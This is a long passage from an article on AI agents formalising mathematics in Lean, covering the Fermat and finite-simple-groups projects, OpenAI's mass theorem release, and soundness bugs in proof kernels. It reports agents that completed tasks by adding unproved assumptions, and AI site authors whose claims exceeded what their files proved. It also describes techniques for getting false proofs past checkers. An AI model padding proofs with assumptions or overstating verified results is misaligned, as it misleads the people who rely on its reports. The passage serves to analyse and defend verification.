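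- A certain 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix, with a row and a column for each corner, has only the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each for half of the total.
- If you delete some rows and the matching columns but keep more than half, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- Some corner has at least as many neighbours among those kept as the largest eigenvalue.

Once Lean accepts the sketch, each lemma becomes a separate task that an agent can prove without compiling the main theorem. When all the lemmas are proved, the theorem follows immediately, and the platform marks it as proved.

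For Fermat, the sketches formed a graph of nearly 30,000 statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent looking for work could see which statements were still open, so it did not have to remember the state of the project. Every statement also had a plain-language description, and agents had instructions to search these descriptions before posting anything new.

Some of the statements were false. Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, they found a false one at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 p.m. But reviewers could miss errors. On the last day, one agent computed a case that a reviewer had only argued about, and found a counterexample to a lemma the reviewer had approved. A false lemma wastes work, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because no agent can prove it.

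The Next Web credits the success entirely to the platform, since the agents and the model stayed the same. Anthropic did not run the experiment that would show whether this is right. The successful run also used new software for coordinating the agents, and it could build on work left over from the earlier attempts. In one of Chen and colleagues' own, smaller projects, six agents on two consumer subscriptions wrote 151,000 lines for a textbook in 13 days, at a cost of about $400. An earlier project without Prove2Me had needed an estimated $100,000 for 130,000 lines. But it also used an older model, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the model with their data.

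### Checking the Fermat proof

Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it imports. If a proof of A imported B, and a proof of B imported A, both would pass and neither theorem would have been established. So Anthropic's staff recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single Lean project, where circular imports are impossible. They made the build fail if the final theorem depended on an unproved step or on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the theorem's statement matches a reference file that uses only Mathlib, and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language, also accepted everything.

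Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for cheating. He had an agent list every line that was not part of a definition or a proof. He read the hundred or so lines it returned and found only a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. He considers it extremely unlikely that the agents exploited a bug.

He says the result "adds nothing" mathematically, since he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, but he thinks it matters a great deal as a demonstration. If agents can formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, he expects people to start formalising new research as it appears. He also told Anthropic that such AI-written proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon". He is continuing his own project because he promised his funders contributions to Mathlib and a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write that document.

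### The classification of finite simple groups

A simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor. The classification lists all the finite ones: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The hard part is proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The 255-page proof of the odd order theorem was an early step. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was finished, but one large case was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

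Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the project. Axiom's staff began on 1 October with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Early on, agents repeatedly finished tasks by adding assumptions that nobody had proved. Lean accepts such a proof because it validly shows that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but that was not the theorem the project needed. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. After that, Axiom split the work into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine into the required result.

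The work also turned up errors in the published proof. Most were typographical errors, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. One involved a lemma in the book by Aschbacher and Smith that equates two quantities. The agents found a group for which one quantity is 1, but the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument relied on equality, so Axiom also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

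The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) calls a group G unbalanced if it has an involution t such that O(centraliser of t) is not contained in O(G). Here O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. An involution is an operation, other than doing nothing, that cancels itself when repeated, and its centraliser is the set of operations in G that commute with it.

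One example is the alternating group on seven symbols, G, which consists of the rearrangements of seven cards that take an even number of swaps. Let t swap cards 1 and 2, and also 3 and 4. Any rearrangement that commutes with t keeps cards 5, 6 and 7 among themselves, so the three rotations of those cards, including the identity, form a normal subgroup of odd order in the centraliser of t. G is simple and has an even number of elements, so O(G) contains only the identity. It therefore does not contain the other two rotations, so G is unbalanced.

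The theorem classifies unbalanced groups, and the classification of simple groups depends on it. In his 1986 proof, John Walter worked with a particular family of simple groups and assumed that the simple groups appearing in certain centralisers would belong to the same family. Axiom's agents found that this assumption fails for PSL₂(49), a group built from 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements. A symmetry of order two fixes exactly the seven elements of a smaller number system inside it. This symmetry produces an involution whose centraliser contains PSL₂(7), which is not in Walter's family.

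Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. A theory that Solomon had published in 1976 suggested another route, which the agents followed to formulate and prove a new theorem. Together with known results, this theorem implies the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that doesn't use the new theorem. The Unbalanced Group Theorem was therefore true all along, but its published proof had a gap for 40 years. Unlike the Fermat formalisation, this one changed what mathematicians could justifiably claim to have proved. So far only Axiom's own team has reviewed whether the final statement is the intended one.

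### What people expected

In November 2024, Wu (2024) started a discussion on the Lean users' chat forum, *The state of finite simple groups*, by asking about a newer, shorter proof of the classification, which runs to around 5,000 pages. Wu thought that formalising it might be "too ambitious to contemplate at the moment". Buzzard replied that it would be "hopeless trying to get humans to do it" because of the length, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. He said he would not be surprised if AI could soon do a decent job of it, because the arguments are elementary compared with those for Fermat, which need a lot of machinery. He was right about the classification, but the agents finished Fermat first, so the machinery was less of an obstacle than he had supposed.

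Much later forecasts were also too cautious. On 3 September 2026, the Chinese science journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, described a team based at Tsinghua University that had used AI to formalise four theorems on the way to the classification, including the odd order theorem. They had written 994,000 lines in seven months, and one of them said that the full classification was still a very long way off. Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later. (Axiom's proof reuses about 1.2 million lines from an existing library named after the Tsinghua college to which three of the team belong.)

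### What the line counts measure

The agents used six billion tokens to produce 13 million lines, or about 460 tokens per line. A line of Lean contains a few dozen tokens at most, so the agents must have spent over nine-tenths of their output on reasoning, reviews, messages and discarded drafts. The average per theorem was about 200,000 tokens, or $10 at the public rate. These figures measure how much work a particular model needed, so they can't be used as a de Bruijn factor.

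For the classification, one can calculate the number of lines of Lean per page of source. *Prove2Me*, by Chen and colleagues, gives the size of an earlier AI formalisation of a 500-page combinatorics textbook. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports on a later formalisation, from November 2026, of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

| Project | Lines | Source pages | Lines per page |
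|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (AI) | 130,000 | 500 | 260 |
| Odd order theorem (people) | 150,000 | 250 | 600 |
| Tsinghua's four theorems (AI) | 994,000 | 1,037 | 960 |
| Stacks Project (AI) | 16 million | 7,500 | 2,100 |
| Finite simple groups (AI) | 43.1 million | 15,000 | 2,900 |

If a line averages 40 characters and a page holds 3 kilobytes, as Wiedijk assumed, the formal classification is nearly 40 times as long as its source, or about ten times the usual de Bruijn factor. But this ratio isn't a true de Bruijn factor, because the two texts don't cover the same mathematics. Articles cite background that the agents had to prove, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books behind the formal version in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Dividing the length of the formal Fermat proof by the 129 pages of the 1995 proof would be misleading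 for the same reason. It would give 100,000 lines per page, but the agents also had to formalise the much longer literature behind those pages.

Repetition also inflates the counts. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and that more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. Prove2Me's main advantage was that agents could work in parallel because each proved its theorem in isolation, but this isolation also meant that they often proved small facts that others had already proved.

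### The cost of rechecking and upkeep

A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. That is about 560 processor-hours, far fewer than the 5,000 that Flyspeck needed for its inequalities, but few people have a computer with that much memory. Buzzard found that the proof takes almost twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. If the time grows in proportion to the number of lines, the classification would take about 19 hours on the same machine. During the project, Lean could not check code as fast as the agents wrote it, so Axiom's engineers added shared storage that let agents reuse results Lean had already checked.

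The length of these proofs is also a problem for independent checkers. Anthropic ran nanoda on the Fermat proof with small patches to make it faster. The company published the patches and says they don't change the rules of the logic. But a second checker is meant to be simple enough for people to trust, and every optimisation gives them more to inspect. The classification is more than three times as long, so it would put a correspondingly heavier load on such a checker.

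The proofs also need maintenance because Lean and Mathlib change constantly. Claude reported that upgrading from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the Fermat proof files, and that 19% needed individual repair. Agents can do the repairs, but someone has to keep paying for them.

Nobody is likely to read these proofs. At one line per second, without sleep, a person would need 150 days for Fermat and 16 months for the classification. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the Fermat proof before publishing it, because the comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics, and its versions of Ribet's and Mazur's theorems are too restricted to cite as the general ones. None of this casts doubt on Fermat's Last Theorem, because the kernel can check the proof without comments, but it makes the millions of lines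 of supporting proof much less useful to anyone else.

Mathlib can't accept the Fermat proof as it stands. Its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them and limit files to 1,500 lines, which over 900 of the Fermat files exceed. Mathlib's reviewers also already have around 3,000 open submissions. Axiom built its Stacks Project library for reuse, linking each formal statement to the text it came from, so very large AI-written libraries need not all be as hard to reuse as the Fermat proof.

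### Why these theorems suited the agents

Both projects started from a proof that people had already written. The agents were therefore working towards a result that was almost certainly true, and they could take their intermediate theorems from a detailed exposition. The exposition was inadequate at the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so Axiom consulted the people who knew that literature best.

A written proof helps AI agents formalise a theorem, but they no longer need one. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean proof as 17.4 million lines, somewhat longer than the one for Fermat's Last Theorem.

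The goals were also fixed. Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that was short enough for anyone to read, and the agents could not make their task easier by changing it. Software rarely comes with a short, fixed statement of what it must do, and whenever its specification changes, the proof has to change too.

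## When the checked statement is not the intended one: OpenAI's theorem release

Most theorems, unlike Fermat's, have no statement in Mathlib yet, so somebody has to write one and may get it wrong. The specification gap is the difference between the statement a kernel has checked and the claim people think it has checked. In October 2026, this gap became a practical problem for hundreds of theorems at once.

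On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean formalisations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. The repository's notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could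 have issues".

It would be natural to conclude that the formalised results are safe. Buzzard examines that conclusion in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He gives four questions that people should ask about a collection of Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Is the Lean statement the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
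4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

In mid-November, nobody had yet worked through all four for many of OpenAI's papers.

### Is it the right statement?

Buzzard illustrates the problem with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is essentially this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The keyword def names the statement without proving it. Lean compiles these lines, and they look like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It needs the conditions that a, b and c are not 0.

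This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had required n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the other multiples follow because, for example, a⁸ is the fourth power of a². Lean would then accept a correct proof of a statement that is named after Fermat's Last Theorem but covers only a small part of it.

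Something similar happened in OpenAI's release, where Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were unfinished and included whatever it had. Paper 194, for instance, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an inequality in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is not the full conjecture, though Buzzard calls it impressive in itself. A reader who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology, has the same shortcoming.

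An expert can usually check quickly whether a short Lean statement matches the informal one. Another of OpenAI's results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig. The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state because Mathlib lacks several of the definitions it needs. One Lean version, which its author has proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

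Axiom's theorem on the finite simple groups also has a long statement. The file that contains it imports over 250,000 lines from a library called Tau Ceti. According to the Lean website, AI writes and reviews the library's code while people set the goals. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups.

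In his view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the largest exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. The proof is good evidence against errors that make the theorem false, but not against errors that make it easier to prove. If one definition accidentally covered too many groups, it would be easier to prove the list complete, and the kernel would accept the proof.

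An error in a shared definition also affects every later theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour formalising mathematics on a large scale but object to calls to do it as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

### Compiling, axioms and kernels

Computers can do most of the work of answering Buzzard's other three questions, but compiling a proof can still be difficult for an outsider. Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for it until he had seen it compile. He also ran it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because code written by an AI could in principle delete his files.

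Code that compiles may still leave the theorem unproved. Lean lets people write *sorry* in place of a missing proof, and then treats the missing step as an axiom. The editor can show check marks next to a theorem even if something it depends on contains a *sorry*, so the Lean reference manual recommends listing the theorem's axioms.

The list of axioms does not reveal a changed definition. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can override the natural numbers or the operations on them and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a file redefines aⁿ so that it always equals 1. Then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ means 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which can be proved without unusual axioms.

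Comparator, the tool that Anthropic used on its Fermat proof, catches this trick. According to its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it checks that every definition used in the proposed solution's statement matches the one in the trusted reference file, called the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. But comparator depends on the challenge file being right. OpenAI's Lean statement for paper 194 is in such a file, so comparator would compare the proof with Corollary 5.4, not with Lech's conjecture.

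Kernels have had soundness bugs, which is why Buzzard asks his last question. The usual precaution is to check the proof with a second kernel, as Anthropic did with nanoda.

A small audit shows how little mechanical checks reveal about whether a formal statement is the intended one. *The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when the AI agents who write the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The new version also used different parts of Lean's own library to prove eight theorems, which made them depend on the axiom of choice, although the agents had promised that they did not. After the agents repaired the files, Lean's kernel and four independently written ones accepted all 26. Yet 13 sentences on the site had claimed more than the files proved. The agents corrected these and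 left 20 other discrepancies for later. In most of those 20, a file proved something about its own definition of a thing, while the page made the claim about the thing itself. This is one site's audit of itself, but the kernels could not have found any of the 13 errors.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no AI can always translate mathematical text faithfully into Lean, a task they call "harder than any computational problem". They rely on a theorem and a set of examples, which support different conclusions.

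The theorem concerns definitions of things that may not exist. For example, a textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists.

The equation x + y = n has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore replaces the nonexistent n with 0 and gives r = 1. The remark then becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, which Lean accepts.

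For an equation this simple, anyone can see the problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether such an n exists. Their proof uses a 1970 result, which implies that for each program there is an equation that has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. So the smallest n without a solution exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a device that could tell whether a program halts on any given input would not be enough, because if the program halts on every input, the device would have to check infinitely many of them before it could answer.

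Definitions that alternate more often between "for every" and "there is" give still harder problems, with no upper bound on the difficulty. The phrase "harder than any computational problem" is shorthand for this. Bastounis and colleagues rank problems by how many successive limits an algorithm must take to solve them, and show that no finite number is enough for the whole family.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a translator that must always either produce a faithful translation or declare that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may leave the question open. For instance, one can write in Lean, "if n is the smallest such number and r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". One can also state separately that n exists, and Lean will not accept that claim as a theorem until someone proves it. Finding out whether such a number exists is the hard part, and that is more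 a question of mathematics than of translation. Human translators who follow any fixed procedure face the same limit. Most published definitions also come with a reason to believe that the thing defined exists.

The examples show a more ordinary problem. One is a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof. The theorem was true, but Lean's acceptance was no evidence that the user's argument was sound. An AI that revises its code until Lean accepts it will often repair or replace the original argument.

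Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that a solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method. The Lean code therefore does not certify every step of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that any of those steps is wrong, and they accept that the code shows the final theorem is correct.

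Their strongest practical example is Meta's Lean translation of 26 textbooks, announced in the spring of 2026. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked for a formalised statement without a fatal error and found none. Meta had checked the translations' faithfulness mainly by asking other AIs. McCarthy's remark covers only one of the 26 books, but it suggests that, at least in that project, AI reviewers were a poor substitute for people who knew the subject.

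None of this undermines a proof whose statement people have fixed and checked beforehand. The AI can then change the argument, since any valid proof will do. On the Lean formalisation leaderboard, for example, people review each problem before adding it, and comparator then checks the solutions. Mathematicians who want to learn from a paper still have reason to care whether the Lean proof follows it, but someone who only needs to know whether a program meets its specification usually does not.

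### Specifications of programs and controllers

Settling the statement first is harder for software than for mathematics. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Software has no comparable library of agreed definitions for what a web browser, a payment system or an aircraft controller should do. Each project must write most of its own specification, so its reviewers are in much the same position as a mathematician facing Axiom's 5,600 lines.

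Even a simple requirement can change when it is written in Lean. A compression program should let users recover their original data, or decompress(compress(data)) = data. In a summary of a conference talk, AI Engineer (2026) describes a Lean version of the compression library zlib for which AI proved this equation. The theorem applies only to inputs smaller than one gibibyte, about 1.07 billion bytes, a condition that the plain-language requirement omits. The condition is easy to see in the Lean statement, but someone told only that the library "provably returns the original data" will not know about it. The equation also doesn't require the program to save space, so a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

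Buzzard's argument that a successful proof is evidence for the statement is also much weaker for programs. The finite simple groups are fixed, so a wrong definition will often make the theorem impossible to prove, whereas a program can be written to fit a wrong specification. If an AI misunderstands the task and writes both the specification and the program, it may produce a valid proof that the program meets the wrong specification. A partial remedy is to test the specification on a few right and wrong outputs before anyone writes the program. Trying the empty list would have exposed the faulty sorting specification described earlier.

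Reviewers of a controller's specification must also check it against the physical world, because it contains measured values such as the braking rate of the car approaching the wall.

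## Errors in the proof checkers themselves: Lean and Rocq in 2026

Even a perfect specification doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof that a program meets it. Rocq's developers publish a list of known soundness bugs. Carneiro recalls in *Lean4Lean* (2025) that Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly because of periodic news of such bugs in Rocq. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but Lean 4 added kernel features for speed, which introduced some bugs.

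In 2026 people began using AI models to search kernels for bugs, and the number of known bugs rose quickly. In March Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported in *Who Watches the Provers?* that a researcher working with Claude had found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. AI-assisted searches found bugs in Lean's kernel that summer.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. According to a security advisory by Brossard (2026), *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the disproof, and Lean listed no axioms for it.

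Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a contradiction. De Moura (2026) explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets people define a new type in terms of existing ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for such a definition and checks that instead. If an existing type took an argument it never used, the argument disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked whether it made sense.

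Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered this bug, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel does check those arguments. The disproof bypassed that part by using metaprogramming, code that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the neglected arguments, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify that the record had the type the proof named. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and it had been fixed about a week earlier, but the version that accepted Kumar's disproof predated the fix. The one expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect was of a kind that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models had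 recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the patched release to the same day, 28 July. (Brossard's advisory of 2 August mistakenly says that no stable release contained the fix.)

### More bugs in July and August

Other bugs were found in the same month as Kumar's disproof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Lean's developers fixed by 22 July. After the Collatz disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to check the kernel and found several more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the fixes up to 10 August. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof,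 and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug.

Two more kernel bugs followed within days, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. One bug involved the kernel's record of expressions it had found equal. If the record showed that a equals b and b equals c, the kernel concluded that a equals c. But the kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete and sometimes fails to identify equal expressions. Chaining the recorded results therefore made the result for a and c depend on which other pairs the kernel had already compared. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two proofs of False, and nanoda rejected both.

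The other bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. If the kernel could not determine this, it treated the answer as "no" instead of rejecting the expression as malformed. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

### Logic, compiler and tampering

All of these were mistakes in the kernel's code. A proof checker can also fail because its logic is inconsistent, because the compiler or runtime underneath it malfunctions, or because someone's code interferes with the checking.

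An inconsistent logic, like Martin-Löf's first type theory, would be the worst case, since even a flawless kernel would accept proofs of False. Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's logic, but a proof about it did contain a mistake. Mario Carneiro had argued that no expression in Lean can have two types that are really different. His argument sorted typing steps into numbered levels and assumed that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i gives a result of level max(i, j). When he began to formalise it, he found that he could guarantee only level i + j, so the argument fails. He still believes the conclusion. Lean's consistency can be proved without it, but a proof that Lean's type checker works correctly needs it in some form.

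*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits, concerns Lean's compiler and its libraries. Lean normally evaluates a calculation inside the kernel, one rule at a time. For long calculations, users can ask Lean to compile the program, run it, and accept the answer. Using GPT-5.6, Trail of Bits found a function for cutting up strings whose compiled version didn't match its mathematical definition. On one extreme input, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Lean could therefore prove that the two strings were equal, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

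This was not a kernel bug. A user who trusts compiled code in a proof adds an axiom saying so, and that axiom appears in the theorem's list of axioms. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

The runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs, is harder to keep out of the trusted base because the official kernel runs on it. In August Lean's developers fixed a counter that could overflow and corrupt memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of False that needed no extra axiom. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. (Tests of lean-zip, the AI-written compression library, exposed another runtime bug, which is the subject of kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*.)

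In January, Hanson (2026) posted an example of tampering, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, on the Lean users' forum. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean loads it. James Hanson's code left a malformed number in memory, which the kernel's fast arithmetic treated as both above and below the same bound. He also derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction, and Lean reported that the proof relied on only one axiom, a standard one. Two tools for rechecking suspicious proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, passed the proof because they loaded the malformed number too. Comparator did not pass it, because it writes the proof out as text and reads the text back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one for which the argument fails.

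Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, wrote in the same discussion that people should view everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users. The kernel assumes everything in its memory was built properly, and Böving doubts anyone could make it safe without that assumption. He suspects a determined attacker could do something similar to Rocq.

### What each defence assumes

An axiom audit is the precaution that takes the least effort. It exposes missing proofs and reliance on compiled code, so it catches the Trail of Bits proof. The audit is reliable only if the kernel is correct and nobody has interfered with it, and it found no problem with the Collatz disproof.

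Rechecking the exported text in a separate process defeats most tampering, because none of the author's code runs there, but the kernel in that process must still be correct. Two of the five soundness bugs on the 10 August list still worked after export and could have caused comparator to accept an invalid proof if no other kernel also checked it.

Running several kernels is useful only if they have different bugs. De Moura argued on 1 August that using multiple kernels still worked, since the Collatz disproof had needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. Later that month, a single false proof used the faulty test for propositions to get past both Lean's kernel and an up-to-date nanoda, which weakened his argument. Kernels that follow the same design can share its mistakes. Carneiro's kernel, lean4lean, is largely a translation of the official one and also had the Collatz bug, though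 Lean's developers believe it did not have the faulty test.

Developers also compare kernels in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of valid and invalid proofs. In Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Breitner calls it a "nice safe walled garden" because it tests only whether a checker judges an exported file correctly, not the export itself.

The most demanding defence is to prove the kernel correct, and even an unfinished attempt can expose bugs. Carneiro was trying to verify a small function that reports whether an expression contains certain variables. The kernel stored the answer in a 20-bit field, and for an extremely deep expression the number did not fit. Lean then printed an error message and continued with the value 0, meaning "no variables". Carneiro couldn't prove the function correct and traced the failure to this soundness bug. Ordinary tests were unlikely to include an expression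 that deep.

### Con-leche and con-ron

*Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) points out that, as of January 2026, nobody had formalised a proof that Lean's logic is sound. By October, Lean came with a kernel called con-leche, which Claude had written in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura announced it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

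The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set, and each proof of a proposition as a member of the corresponding set, so that everything proved is true. False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. Con-leche also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

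The theorem does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To get past both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit matching errors in Lean's compiler or runtime and in Rust's. A new command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs a proof through con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, inside a sandbox.

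Verified kernels still need an assumption, because a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical, and this would contradict G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if the system is consistent, then G has no proof", which is the same as "if the system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

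The theorem that con-leche never accepts a proof of False assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Without that assumption, the theorem would come very close to a proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof and con-leche checks proofs in Lean's logic. Carneiro's model of Lean, which con-leche's proof follows, adds inaccessible cardinals to the standard axioms of set theory. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them already satisfy all the standard axioms. Each further level in Lean's hierarchy of types requires more of them. Most mathematicians would accept the consistency assumption, but no proof assistant can remove it without assuming something at least as strong.

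Using Lean to verify a Lean kernel is also somewhat circular. If the official kernel has another bug, it might have accepted a faulty proof about con-leche. But other kernels can recheck that proof, and Claude would have had to come across a bug that happened to help with this particular theorem.

### Paulson's criticism of large kernels

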